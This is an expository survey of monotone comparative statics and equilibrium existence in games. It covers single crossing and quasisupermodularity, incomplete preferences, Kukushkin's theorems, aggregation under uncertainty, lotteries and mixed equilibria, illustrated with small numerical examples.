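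A player with several criteria satisfies both halves if each criterion has the single crossing property. If a higher action is at least as good on every criterion and better on one, it stays at least as good on every criterion and better on that one as t rises. The same holds for a lower action as t falls. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, find that when actions form a chain, this is enough for the undominated choices to rise in the weak set order.

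The proof is short when the actions form a finite chain and "better than" is transitive. Let x be undominated at t, and let t′ be higher than t. If x is dominated at t′, then some action y that is undominated at t′ is better than x there, because the set is finite and the preference transitive. If y were lower than x, the second half of the condition would make y better than x at t too, but x is undominated at t. So y is higher than x, and for every undominated action at t, some undominated action at t′ is at least as high. The same argument, using the first half of the condition, shows that for every undominated action at t′, some undominated action at t is at least as low.

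The strong set order is too much to ask for. Suppose the manager who ignores differences of up to 2 chooses among three actions:

| Own action | Profit, low t | Profit, high t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 |

Profits have increasing differences, since between the low t and the high t the gain from 0 to 1 rises from −4 to −1 and the gain from 1 to 2 stays at 2. The good enough actions are 0 and 2 at the low t and all three at the high t. These sets are not ranked by the strong set order, which would require 1 to be good enough at the low t because 1 is the meet of 2 from the low-t set and 1 from the high-t set.

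### Equilibria when strategies form chains

A finite game where each player's actions form a chain has an equilibrium if each player's set of undominated responses rises in the weak set order as the others' actions rise. Suppose every player starts at the lowest action and then moves to some undominated response. The new list of actions is at least as high as the old one, so by the weak set order each player has an undominated response to the new list that is at least as high as the action just chosen. Repeating this step gives a rising sequence of lists, which must stop because the game is finite and can stop only at an equilibrium.

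This argument uses only the second half of Kukushkin's condition, and the version that starts from the highest actions and moves down uses only the first half. Either half therefore guarantees an equilibrium in a finite game of this kind. Even the literal conditions guarantee one, because they include the strict clause.

In an infinite game, a sequence of improvements might never end. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, assumes that each player's actions form a chain with a lowest and a highest element, that "better than" is transitive and satisfies both halves of the single crossing condition, and that no player can make an infinite sequence of improvements while the others' actions stay fixed. An equilibrium then exists, and players can reach one from any starting point in finitely many steps if, at each step, one player switches to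 an undominated response that is better than that player's current action.

To reach it, players first make only moves that lower their own actions, until none is left. Kukushkin shows that from then on every available move raises the mover's action. Infinitely many upward moves would include infinitely many by the same player. By the first half of the condition, each of these would still be an improvement if the others chose their highest actions. That player could then improve forever against a fixed choice by the others, which the assumptions rule out. The same reasoning with the lowest actions shows that the downward moves end too. With two players, every sequence of such improvements ends at an equilibrium, whatever the order of moves.

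Good enough choice meets these assumptions if payoffs are bounded above and have increasing differences. Every improvement exceeds the tolerance of 2, so a payoff that is bounded above can't improve infinitely often. Kukushkin's 2010 paper has another version for complete chains, which replaces the ban on infinite sequences of improvements with a weak continuity condition.

The assumption that there is a lowest action can't be dropped. In Kukushkin's 2013 example, two players each choose a positive number no greater than 1, and each wants to choose half of the other's number. The payoffs have increasing differences. Each player accepts any choice whose payoff is within ε of the ideal, where ε is less than 1. An acceptable choice is then at most (1 + ε)/2 times the other player's number. Each number would have to be smaller than the other, so the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate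 one.

Nor can transitivity. In a game from the 2010 paper, the first player chooses a number from 0 to 4 and the second chooses low or high. The first player ranks only these pairs:

| Second player's choice | The first player prefers | Undominated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 to 4, 4 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 3 | 2 |
| High | 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 0 | 1 |

The second player prefers low if the first chooses 0 or 1, and high otherwise. Both halves of the condition hold. Against low, the first player's only preference for a higher number over a lower one is for 4 over 0, and it also holds against high. Against high, the only preferences for a lower number over a higher one are for 1 over 3 and 2 over 4, and both also hold against low. The game still has no equilibrium, because the second player answers 2 with high, the first answers high with 1, the second answers 1 with low, and the first answers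 low with 2. If the first player's preferences were transitive, 2 would be better than 1 against low, and therefore also against high, so 1 would be dominated there.

### When no rising choice exists

The classical proof picks one best response for each situation so that the choices rise, and then applies Tarski's theorem. With several criteria this may be impossible even though Kukushkin's theorem applies. Kukushkin (2015), in *The single crossing conditions for incomplete preferences*, constructs a player with two criteria who chooses a number from −2 to 2 when the parameter s lies between −1 and 1. The undominated choices are:

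- for positive s, −1 and every number strictly between 2 − s and 2,
- for s = 0, −1 and 1, and
- for negative s, 1 and every number strictly between −2 and −2 − s.

Every selection from these sets falls somewhere as s rises. Suppose one never does. If it picks 2 − c at some positive s, then c lies strictly between 0 and s, so at the parameter value c it can pick nothing higher than 2 − c. Every undominated choice at c other than −1 is higher than 2 − c, so the selection picks −1 there. In either case, then, it picks −1 at some positive value of s. By symmetry it picks 1 at some negative value, so it falls from 1 to −1 as s rises, which contradicts the supposition.

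Kukushkin proves that such selections do exist if actions and parameter values form chains and the preference is an *interval order* that satisfies both halves of the condition and allows no infinite sequence of improvements. An interval order assigns an interval to each action and ranks one action above another when its interval lies entirely above the other's. Good enough choice uses an interval order, because each action's interval runs from u to u + ε.

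Rising selections matter most when players want to do less as others do more, because climbing from the lowest actions no longer works. Kukushkin shows that if each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and a weighted sum of the others' actions, the game has an approximate equilibrium for any positive tolerance. The weights may be positive or negative, but any two players must put the same weight on each other's actions. Each player's actions must be real numbers with a lowest and a highest, and payoffs must be bounded above and have increasing differences in the player's own action and the weighted sum. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier game of three players in a ring, because each player there responds to a neighbour who doesn't respond in return.

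### Why "good enough" needs numbers

For good enough choice, the single crossing property of the original payoffs is not sufficient. The four payoffs used earlier, 0, 3, 1 and 2, have this property even though the gain from the higher action falls from 3 to 1. A player who ignores differences of up to 2 accepts only the higher action at the low value but either action at the high value, so the first half of Kukushkin's condition fails.

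A tolerance of 2 is meaningful only if payoff differences are, so relabelling the payoffs can change which choices are good enough. A player who accepts anything within a fixed percentage of the best payoff is applying a fixed tolerance to the logarithm of the payoff, so the logarithm, rather than the payoff itself, needs increasing differences.

If a payoff function lacks a maximum, raising its value at the missing point to the limit it approaches avoids the need for tolerances, but it can create an equilibrium with no approximate equilibrium of the original game near it. In an example from Kukushkin's 2015 paper, two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. Each wants a number just below 3/4 if the other's number is at least 3/4, and just below 1/2 otherwise, so neither ever has an exact best response. The repaired game has equilibria at (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 3/4). But in the original game, a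 player who chooses a number just below 3/4 gives the other a reason to drop to just below 1/2, so there is no approximate equilibrium near (3/4, 3/4).

### Strategies with several parts

All of Kukushkin's equilibrium theorems assume that each player's actions form a chain. When an action has several parts, the undominated action y that replaces x in the proof may be incomparable with x, in which case neither half of the condition applies.

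Even the set of undominated actions may not be a sublattice. Suppose the student deciding whether to attend lectures and do problem sets now gets two marks. Lectures raise the first mark by 2 and lower the second by 1, while problem sets lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 2. Relative to doing neither, the payoffs are (2, −1) for lectures, (−1, 2) for problem sets and (1, 1) for both. Each mark is a sum of separate effects, so it is supermodular. But doing neither is the only dominated choice, since doing both gives a higher value of each mark. The undominated set therefore contains lectures alone and problem sets alone but not their meet, which is doing neither.

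Ghosal (2010), in *Complementarity with incomplete preferences*, uses a four-point example with the same ranking, in which the top is better than the bottom and no other pair is ranked. Ghosal then adds *monotone closure*, which requires that if one action is higher than another and neither is better, then both are undominated or neither is. Together with "not worse" versions of quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property, this makes the greatest and least undominated responses rise, and Tarski's theorem gives an equilibrium. But monotone closure is a strong requirement. The manager above violates it at the low t, where profits of 6 and 8 are unranked but only 8 is good enough.

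Without some such addition, the literal conditions no longer guarantee an equilibrium, even in a very small game. Suppose the student's tutor decides whether to hold extra sessions and wants to hold them exactly when the student does the problem sets. The student's two marks are now:

| Student's choice | No sessions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Lectures only | (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
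| Problem sets only | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Both | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Without sessions, problem sets alone are better than lectures alone, doing both is better than doing neither, and no other pair is comparable. Quasisupermodularity requires nothing here because neither activity alone is comparable with doing nothing. With sessions, lectures alone are better than nothing, so quasisupermodularity requires that adding lectures to the problem sets also be an improvement, and it is. Problem sets alone are worse than nothing, so they impose no requirement. The single crossing property requires only that doing both remain better than doing neither when the tutor holds sessions, and it does.

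The game has no equilibrium. If the tutor holds no sessions, the student's undominated choices are problem sets alone and both activities, and the tutor responds to either by holding sessions. If the tutor holds sessions, the student attends lectures only, and the tutor responds by canceling the sessions.

The example violates the second half of Kukushkin's condition, since lectures alone are better than both activities when there are sessions but not when there are none. So it doesn't settle whether the two-sided condition is enough for an equilibrium when strategies have several parts, a question Kukushkin left open in 2010 and again in 2013. In the 2013 paper, Kukushkin calls the restriction to chains "extremely irritating" and reports neither a way to remove it nor a counterexample.

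Later work has only partly closed the gap. *Maximizing a preference relation on complete chains and lattices* (Kukushkin 2023) defines quasisupermodularity for any binary relation, but nearly all of its results about lattices require complete rankings. Che and colleagues find that, on a general lattice, ensuring that the undominated choices of a player with several criteria rise requires cardinal forms of complementarity and assumptions about the curvature of the criteria. A likely reason is that the usual way to find undominated choices is to maximise weighted sums of the criteria. This finds them all only if the criteria have a suitable shape, and a weighted sum inherits supermodularity but not quasisupermodularity.

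### Completing the ranking

Another approach is to complete each player's partial ranking by filling in the missing comparisons. Any action that is best in the complete ranking is undominated in the original, so an equilibrium of the completed game is also an equilibrium of the original game. Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) uses this link to study competition between firms that pursue several objectives.

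Completion works well if each criterion is quasisupermodular in the player's own action and has the single crossing property. We can then put the criteria in any order of priority and compare payoffs in dictionary order. To check the single crossing property, suppose a higher action is better than a lower one at t. If it is better on the first criterion, it remains so at t′. If it ties on the first criterion and is better on the second, then at t′ it is at least as good on the first and still better on the second, so it is better overall. The weak clause, quasisupermodularity and the case of more than two criteria follow in the same way.

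The completed payoffs form a chain, so every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in undominated responses, even if actions have several parts. This doesn't require adding the criteria together. However, different priorities among the criteria can lead to different equilibria. Bade acknowledges this multiplicity as a drawback of incomplete preferences, which make profitable deviations harder to find.

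If the partial ranking doesn't come from well-behaved criteria, there may be no suitable completion. Completing the ranking separately at each parameter value can break the single crossing property, so we have to fill in comparisons consistently across values. Kukushkin, Quah and Shirai (2016), in *A counterexample on the completion of preferences with single crossing differences*, describe a player who chooses among numbers from −9 to 9 at a low and a high parameter value. Here are the comparisons that rule out one way of ranking 1 and −1:

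| Parameter | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Low | 5 to 1, 3 to 1, −1 to 2, −1 to 4, 9 to 6, 7 to 8 |
| High | 6 to 3, 2 to 7, 8 to 5, 4 to 9 |

Suppose a complete ranking with the single crossing property extends these preferences and puts 1 at least as high as −1 at the low value. Then 3 is better than 2 at the low value, because 3 is better than 1 and −1 is better than 2. Similarly, 5 is better than 4. By single crossing, both hold at the high value too. There, 6 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 7, so 6 is better than 7. In the same way, 8 is better than 9. In both cases the lower number is better at the high value, so by single crossing it is also better at the low value. Then at the low value 9 is better than 6, 6 than 7, 7 than 8, and 8 than 9, which is a cycle.

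A similar set of preferences, mostly among the negative numbers, rules out ranking −1 at least as high as 1, so no complete ranking is possible. Yet we can add every comparison that follows from transitivity and single crossing without reaching a contradiction. The result is a transitive partial ranking that satisfies both halves of Kukushkin's condition.

Kukushkin, Quah and Shirai present the example as a set of observed choices and use the strict single crossing property, but the argument also works for strict preferences and the ordinary single crossing property. The example shows that Kukushkin's existence theorem covers players whose preferences have no completion with the single crossing property. The numbers from −9 to 9 form a finite chain, so a game with such a player has an equilibrium if the other players also satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

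### Incomparable actions and incomparable payoffs

Incomparable actions and incomparable payoffs are separate problems that need different remedies, and either can occur without the other. A firm that chooses a price and an advertising budget has incomparable actions but may still rank all its profits. The manager who ignores small differences has incomparable payoffs even when choosing a single number.

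Che and colleagues (2026) study incomparable actions in strategy sets that aren't lattices, for players who maximise an ordinary payoff function. Their work covers finite sets, like the six points, and also the set of experiments an observer could run to learn about an unknown state of the world, ordered by how much they reveal. An experiment that reveals nothing is at the bottom and one that reveals everything is at the top, but two experiments in between need not have a join.

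When payoffs are incomparable, best responses often rise only in the weak set order, so existence proofs need fixed point theorems for set-valued maps whose values have little structure. Smithson published such a theorem for general posets in 1971, and the climb from the lowest actions is its simplest case. *On Smithson's fixed point theorem for order preserving multifunctions* (Kono and Voorneveld, 2026) shows that the original proof contains errors and gives a new one. Yu (2024) extends two related results, one by Abian and Brown and one by Markowsky, from functions to set-valued maps.

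Che and colleagues' weak comparative statics handles both problems. Their fixed point theorem requires neither a lattice of strategies nor best responses that rise in the strong set order, though it needs mild topological assumptions. They apply it to players with incomplete preferences and to coalitions that choose Pareto-optimal responses, meaning that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. One of their examples is a game between firms with several divisions, each with its own objective. Under these weaker assumptions, the equilibria need not form a complete lattice. Minimal and maximal equilibria exist, but there may be several of each and no single lowest or highest equilibrium.

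## Sums, expectations and mixed strategies

When a player doesn't know what the others will do, the usual approach is to weight each column of the payoff table by its probability and add the columns. This preserves supermodularity and increasing differences, because adding two inequalities of either kind, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another of the same kind. It need not preserve the ordinal conditions, quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property.

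Suppose a shop decides whether to open on Sundays. Its gain from opening depends on whether the café next door opens and on whether a rival shop is aggressive or passive:

| Rival's type | Gain, café closed | Gain, café open |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −1 | −3 |
| Passive | 2 | 2 |
| Equal chance of each | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Against either type the gain never changes sign, so the single crossing property holds. But a shop that thinks the two types are equally likely opens only when the café is closed. Single crossing allows the loss to grow from 1 to 3, which increasing differences would rule out. Amir and Rietzke's relaxation for comparing just two problems doesn't help, since this example has only two.

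The same sum can arise without uncertainty, for example when a player must choose one action for dealings with two opponents at once, or adds up payoffs over several periods.

Quasisupermodularity can fail in the same way. Yu takes four points of the plane, which form a lattice whose bottom is (1, 1) and whose top is (4, 5). Let f be the first coordinate and g minus the second:

| Point | f | g | f + g |
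|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| (4, 5) | 4 | −5 | −1 |

The function f is supermodular, since 2 + 3 = 1 + 4. The function g is quasisupermodular because it is strictly decreasing, so the premises of the two clauses never hold for incomparable points. The sum f + g violates the strict clause, because going from (1, 1) to (3, 2) raises it from 0 to 1, while going from (2, 3) to (4, 5) leaves it at −1.

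If we change g's values −3 and −2 to −4 and −3, its ranking stays the same, but the sum becomes 0, −2, 0, −1, which is supermodular. So the rankings of f and g don't determine whether their sum is quasisupermodular.

### An unknown cost

Suppose we know a player's benefit f(x, t) from each action but not the action's cost, which doesn't depend on t. The payoff is f(x, t) + g(x), where g could be any function. If f has increasing differences, so does the payoff, because g(x′) − g(x) appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The payoff therefore has the single crossing property. Conversely, if f(x, t) + g(x) has the single crossing property for every g, then f has increasing differences.

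To prove it, take x below x′ and t below t′, and choose g so that the player is indifferent between x and x′ at t:

g(x′) − g(x) = −[f(x′, t) − f(x, t)].

By the weak clause, x′ is at least as good as x at t′, so f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) + g(x′) − g(x) ≥ 0. Substituting for g gives

f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

The proof works for payoffs in any ordered abelian group. If actions are real numbers, costs proportional to the action are enough. With payoffs 0, 3, 1 and 2, the gain from action 1 falls from 3 to 1, and a cost of 2 changes these gains to 1 and −1.

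Supermodularity has a similar converse. Let x be a list of quantities, in a sublattice of n-dimensional space, and let p be a list of prices, which may be negative. If f(x) − p·x is quasisupermodular for every p, then f is supermodular. For incomparable x and y, the step from x∧y to x adds the same quantities d as the step from y to x∨y. Choose p so that p·d = f(x) − f(x∧y), which is possible because d isn't zero. Then x and x∧y are equally good after paying for them, and the weak clause gives

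f(x∨y) − f(y) ≥ p·d = f(x) − f(x∧y).

In Yu's lattice the two steps differ, since (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1) and (4, 5) − (2, 3) = (2, 2). This is why g isn't supermodular there, even though it is linear.

Suppose a consumer values tea alone at 2, lemon alone at 2 and both at 3. Adding an item always raises the value, so these values are quasisupermodular. If tea costs 1.5, the consumer buys only tea when lemon costs 3 and only lemon when it costs 0.5. A lower price for lemon thus reduces purchases of tea, which could not happen if the values were supermodular. Chambers and Echenique's result that purchases can't refute supermodularity doesn't apply, because it requires freedom to choose the utility numbers. Here the consumer subtracts spending from value, so the values are amounts of money.

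### Beliefs that change with a signal

In a *Bayesian game*, each player observes a private signal, or type, before acting, and the signal may change the player's beliefs about everything else. An equilibrium consists of a rule for each player that assigns an action to each signal. The theory of complementarities is used to find rules that rise with the signal, and this requires a player's expected gain to have the single crossing property in the signal.

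Suppose a company decides whether to drill for oil. If there is none, it stops early and loses 1. If there is a little, it builds a platform that never pays for itself and loses 6. If there is plenty, it gains 4. The gain changes sign only once as the amount of oil rises, though it doesn't rise steadily. Compare a low signal with two possible versions of a high signal:

| Signal | None | A little | Plenty | Expected gain |
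|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.5 |
| High, first version | 10% | 50% | 40% | −1.5 |
| High, second version | 10% | 5% | 85% | 3 |

After either high signal, the probability of finding at least any given amount is no lower than after the low signal, so both high signals are good news in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. But with the first version, the company drills after the low signal and not after the high one.

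The second version satisfies a stronger condition. The ratio of each probability after the high signal to the one after the low signal rises with the amount of oil, from 0.2 to 0.5 to about 2.1. This is log-supermodularity of the probabilities, the condition from the earlier pricing example. If the gain crosses zero once, from negative to positive, as the amount of oil rises, this condition ensures that a positive expected gain after the low signal stays positive after the high one. Let r be a positive number that is at least the ratio wherever the gain is negative and at most the ratio wherever the gain is positive. Moving to the high signal multiplies the probability of each loss by at most r and of each profit by at least r, so the new expected gain is at least r times the old one.

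If the gain always rose with the amount of oil, stochastic dominance alone would have been enough. A modeller who assumes more about beliefs can therefore assume less about payoffs. *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (Athey, 1998) derives necessary and sufficient pairs of such conditions, one on payoffs and one on probabilities, and applies them to investment, auctions and pricing.

Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, presents a theorem of Van Zandt and Vives that uses the cardinal conditions. Each player's payoff must be supermodular in their own action and have increasing differences between that action and both the others' actions and all the types. Players with higher types must also believe that others' types are higher, in the sense of stochastic dominance. The game then has a greatest and a least equilibrium, and actions rise with types in both. All other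 equilibria, including any in which actions don't rise with types, lie between these two. In Vives's example, people with private costs decide whether to adopt a technology that is more useful when others adopt it. In the greatest and least equilibria, each person adopts when their cost is below some threshold.

### When every average keeps the property

A player's gain may also depend directly on the parameter, as the shop's does. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, find exactly when averaging preserves the single crossing property in that case. Let f(t) and g(t) be the gains from a higher action against two types of rival, each with the single crossing property. They satisfy *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, whenever one is a loss and the other a profit, the size of the loss divided by the profit doesn't rise with t. This holds if and only if every sum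 αf + βg with non-negative weights has the single crossing property.

The interesting case is g(t) < 0 < f(t). We can set β = 1, since only the ratio of the weights matters. The sum is then non-negative at t when α ≥ −g(t)/f(t), and at a higher t′ when α ≥ −g(t′)/f(t′). If −g/f doesn't rise from t to t′, every α that makes the sum non-negative at t also does so at t′, and the same holds with "positive" in place of "non-negative". If −g/f does rise, setting α = −g(t)/f(t) makes the player indifferent at t and gives a loss at t′. The proof about unknown costs uses the same argument, with a cost in place of the belief.

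For the shop, the ratio of loss to gain rises from 1/2 to 3/2 when the café opens. If the probability of a passive rival lies between 1/3 and 3/5, the shop opens only when the café is closed. If the café's opening also raised the gain against a passive rival from 2 to 6, the ratio would stay at 1/2 and single crossing would hold for every belief, even though the loss against an aggressive rival would grow. So signed-ratio monotonicity is weaker than increasing differences.

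With more than two types, it is enough to check the condition for every pair. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, note that a typo in the published theorem leaves out the requirement that each gain have the single crossing property on its own. Without that requirement, a single type whose gain goes from 1 to −1 would satisfy the theorem's condition, because there is no ratio to check.

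Curvature in how a firm values money can also break the condition. Suppose a small plant earns 4 million whatever the demand, while a large one earns 2 million or 8 million with equal probability. A cut in fixed costs then adds 4 million to every profit. A firm that maximises expected profit chooses the large plant before and after. Now introduce a tax of three quarters on profits above 8 million:

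| | Gain from large plant, weak demand | Gain from large plant, strong demand | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| After the cut | −2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The ratio of loss to profit rises from 1/2 to 2, and the firm switches to the small plant when its costs fall.

Without the tax, an owner who values money by its logarithm does the opposite. This owner is indifferent before the cut, because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4, and prefers the large plant after it, because 6 × 12 is more than 8 × 8. Logarithmic utility has *decreasing absolute risk aversion*, meaning that richer people accept more gambles of a given size. Quah and Strulovici prove that a monopolist with this attitude to risk, facing uncertain demand, produces more when its marginal cost falls, apart from ties. They assume that in states of higher demand the market price is higher and falls by a smaller percentage when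 output rises.

One utility function is *less risk-averse* than another if the second ranks a sure outcome above a lottery whenever the first does, and likewise for "at least as high as". The expected gain from taking the sure outcome y instead of the lottery is the average of u(y) − u(x) over the lottery's outcomes x. Higher types are therefore more risk-averse exactly when all these averages have the single crossing property in the type. Curello and colleagues use this to show that risk aversion rises with the type if and only if each difference u(y) − u(x) has the property and, for each y, these differences satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

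The outcomes don't have to be sums of money. If a player maximises expected utility, we can use choices between lotteries to compare the steps between three levels a, b and d in rising order, which we couldn't do from the ranking alone. If the player prefers an even chance of a or d to getting b for sure, the step from b to d is larger than the step from a to b.

With several rivals, t is a list of types, and checking the ratio condition for every pair of lists is demanding. Quah and Strulovici need it only for comparable lists, if the gain also has the single crossing property in the types and satisfies a similar ratio condition across the rivals. They apply this to firms that set prices after seeing private signals about demand. Suppose a firm is risk-neutral and its rivals' prices rise with their signals. If its demand is log-supermodular and increasing in the rivals' prices, and the probabilities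 of the signals are also log-supermodular, then its expected profit is log-supermodular in its own price and signal. The firm's best price therefore rises with its signal.

### Choosing between lotteries

So far the player has compared definite actions and averaged over circumstances. Orderly choices are harder to guarantee when the options themselves are lotteries with no natural order. In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) ask when every pair of lotteries has single-crossing differences, meaning that the sign of the gain from choosing one lottery over the other changes in only one direction as the type θ rises.

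In their example, the type θ runs from −1 to 1, and there are three outcomes, worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2 to type θ. Every type ranks the outcomes in the same order. But an even chance of the first or the third is worth 1, so a type prefers the middle outcome for sure only if θ² > 1/2. Types near −1 and 1 choose the sure outcome, and those in between choose the lottery.

Signed-ratio monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because it concerns sums with non-negative weights, while the difference between two lotteries gives positive weights to some outcomes and negative weights to others. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) draws the same distinction.

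Kartik and colleagues prove that the condition holds for all lotteries if and only if utility has the form

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and are *ratio-ordered*. When f₂ is positive, this essentially means that f₁/f₂ always rises or always falls with θ. If there is a lowest and a highest type, the result has a simpler form. After rescaling, each type's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of those two types, and the weight on the highest type rises with θ.

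The main step of the argument supposes that the lowest and highest types are both indifferent between two lotteries. The sign of the difference in expected utility can move in only one direction as the type rises, so if it is zero at both ends, it is zero throughout, and every type in between is indifferent too. The utility of a type in between must therefore be a combination of the utilities of the two extreme types. The 2019 version of the paper notes the similarity to a theorem of John Harsanyi, in which a society that respects unanimous preferences over lotteries must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

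Increasing differences don't guarantee single crossing over lotteries. Suppose a voter at position θ loses |a − θ| from policy a, so that payoffs have increasing differences, and the choice is between policy 1 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 2. Voters at 0 and 2 are indifferent, but a voter at 1 prefers the sure policy. If losses are the squares of these distances, every voter's expected loss is exactly 1 higher under the lottery. Kartik and colleagues show that, among losses of the form |a − θ|ᶻ, only the square guarantees single crossing for all lotteries. When single crossing holds and the number of voters is odd, majority voting ranks lotteries as the median voter does.

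Sums over time raise the same problem. Someone who discounts each year by a factor δ prefers receiving 5 in the second year to receiving 1 in the first and 6 in the third only if δ is between 1/3 and 1/2. People who are either more or less patient than that make the opposite choice.

### Payoffs that can't be averaged

To compute an expected payoff, we multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. If the probabilities are rational, we can compare lotteries with payoffs in any ordered abelian group. For example, to compare c with a lottery that gives a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, we compare 3c with a + 2b. If the payoffs are pairs of real numbers in dictionary order, the probabilities can also be irrational.

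In the earlier example, a hospital that joins a shared emergency service gains (0, −3) if the other stays out and (10, −5) if it joins. If the other joins with probability p, the expected gain is (10p, −3 − 2p), which is positive for every p above zero. Each hospital joins if there is any chance that the other will, so no equilibrium has both randomising.

Such payoffs can leave a game without an equilibrium in mixed strategies, although John Nash proved that every finite game with real payoffs has one. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wants above all to match Bob and, other things equal, prefers heads, while Bob wants only to mismatch. If Bob chooses heads with probability q, Ann gets (q, 1) from heads and (1 − q, 0) from tails, so she plays heads if q is at least 1/2 and tails otherwise. But Bob plays tails if Ann plays heads, and heads if she plays tails, so the game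 has no equilibrium.

Expected payoffs aren't defined in a chain without addition. For example, the ranking of school grades doesn't tell us whether an even chance of an A or an E is better than a C. With only two grades, we could rank lotteries by the probability of the better one, but with three or more, the order of the grades isn't enough to rank some lotteries. Kukushkin (2017), in *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games*, allows payoffs in any chain and so "inevitably" considers only pure strategies.

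Assigning numbers to the levels would make mixing possible, but the result would depend on the numbers. In an example from *Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (2017), an established firm and a newcomer each choose packaging X or Y. The newcomer gains 2 by choosing Y instead of X if the established firm uses X, and loses 3 if the established firm uses Y. In the mixed equilibrium, the established firm must keep the newcomer indifferent, so it uses X with probability 3/5. This probability falls to 1/2 if the newcomer's best payoff rises from 4 to 5, and to 3/7 if that payoff rises to 6, although the ranking of outcomes is the same in all three cases.

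The paper proposes a substitute based on possibility theory, which grades how plausible events are without using probabilities. A strategy gives each action a level on a finite scale, and at least one action must get the top level. The plausibility of an outcome is the lowest of the levels of the actions that lead to it. Players judge a strategy by its worst plausible outcome, but an outcome that isn't fully plausible can't lower the strategy's value below a floor, which rises as the outcome becomes less plausible. In a *possibilistic mixed equilibrium*, no player can raise this value by changing only their own strategy.

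Every finite game with payoffs on such a scale has an equilibrium of this kind, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff tables. However, the equilibrium may be uninformative. In a game with two payoff levels where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, the only possibilistic equilibrium leaves both actions fully open to both players and gives each the lowest value. The paper interprets these strategies as commitments in a negotiation, not as random choices. The method also isn't purely ordinal, because it places payoffs and plausibility on the same scale. Relabelling the payoffs but not the plausibility levels can change which strategies are better.

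### Bounds on mixed equilibria

Games with complementarities have equilibria in pure strategies, but they may have mixed equilibria as well. The ordinal conditions restrict which actions a mixed equilibrium can use, whatever numbers represent the players' rankings. Take a finite quasisupermodular game, and let b be a player's least best response when all the others choose their lowest actions. Let x be an action that isn't at or above b. Since x∧b is lower than b, it isn't a best response, so b is better than x∧b. By the strict clause of quasisupermodularity, x∨b is then better than x. By the single crossing property, x∨b remains better than x whatever the others do, so a player who maximises expected payoff never uses x.

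We can therefore delete every such action for every player and repeat the argument with the new lowest actions. This is the upward iteration that finds the least pure equilibrium, so every mixed equilibrium lies above it. The same argument from the highest actions shows that every mixed equilibrium lies below the greatest pure equilibrium.

Mixed equilibria between the least and greatest equilibria can fall when the incentive to take higher actions rises. Suppose two firms decide whether to adopt a standard. A firm that adopts alone loses 1, and each gains 1 if both adopt. In the mixed equilibrium, each adopts with probability 1/2. If the gain from joint adoption rises to 3, this probability falls to 1/4, because a firm is now indifferent at a lower probability that the other adopts. In both cases, neither firm adopts in the least equilibrium and both adopt in the greatest.

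If the actions form a chain, we can treat lotteries over them as strategies, order them by stochastic dominance, and apply the lattice theory directly. But if an action has two parts, the lotteries generally don't form a lattice. Suppose one student tosses a coin to decide whether to do both lectures and problem sets or neither, while another tosses a coin to decide which one of the two to do. Two lotteries lie below both of these: an even chance of lectures only or nothing, and an even chance of problem sets only or nothing. A greatest lower bound would lie above both of these lower bounds, so it would have to include lectures with probability at least 1/2 and problem sets with probability at least 1/2. It could never include both together, because the second student never does both, so it would always include exactly one. But to lie below the first student's lottery, it would have to include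 neither at least half the time, so no greatest lower bound exists.

The theory's extension to strategy sets that aren't lattices, which Che and colleagues call *pseudo lattices*, covers these lotteries. If the actions form a compact set with a highest and a lowest action, the greatest lottery puts probability one on the highest action, the least lottery puts probability one on the lowest, and compactness guarantees the bounds of chains.

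Che and colleagues use their fixed point theorem for such sets to prove that the extreme pure equilibria bound the mixed ones, without assuming that payoffs are continuous. They also study *perfect equilibria*, a refinement introduced by Reinhard Selten. These are limits of equilibria in games where players can't avoid small mistakes, so every open set of actions has some minimal probability. Players in such a game choose among lotteries from the start, so looking only at pure strategies doesn't avoid the lack of a lattice. For a broad class of supermodular games, Che and colleagues find that pure-strategy perfect equilibria exist and that the set of perfect equilibria rises when a parameter makes higher actions more attractive.
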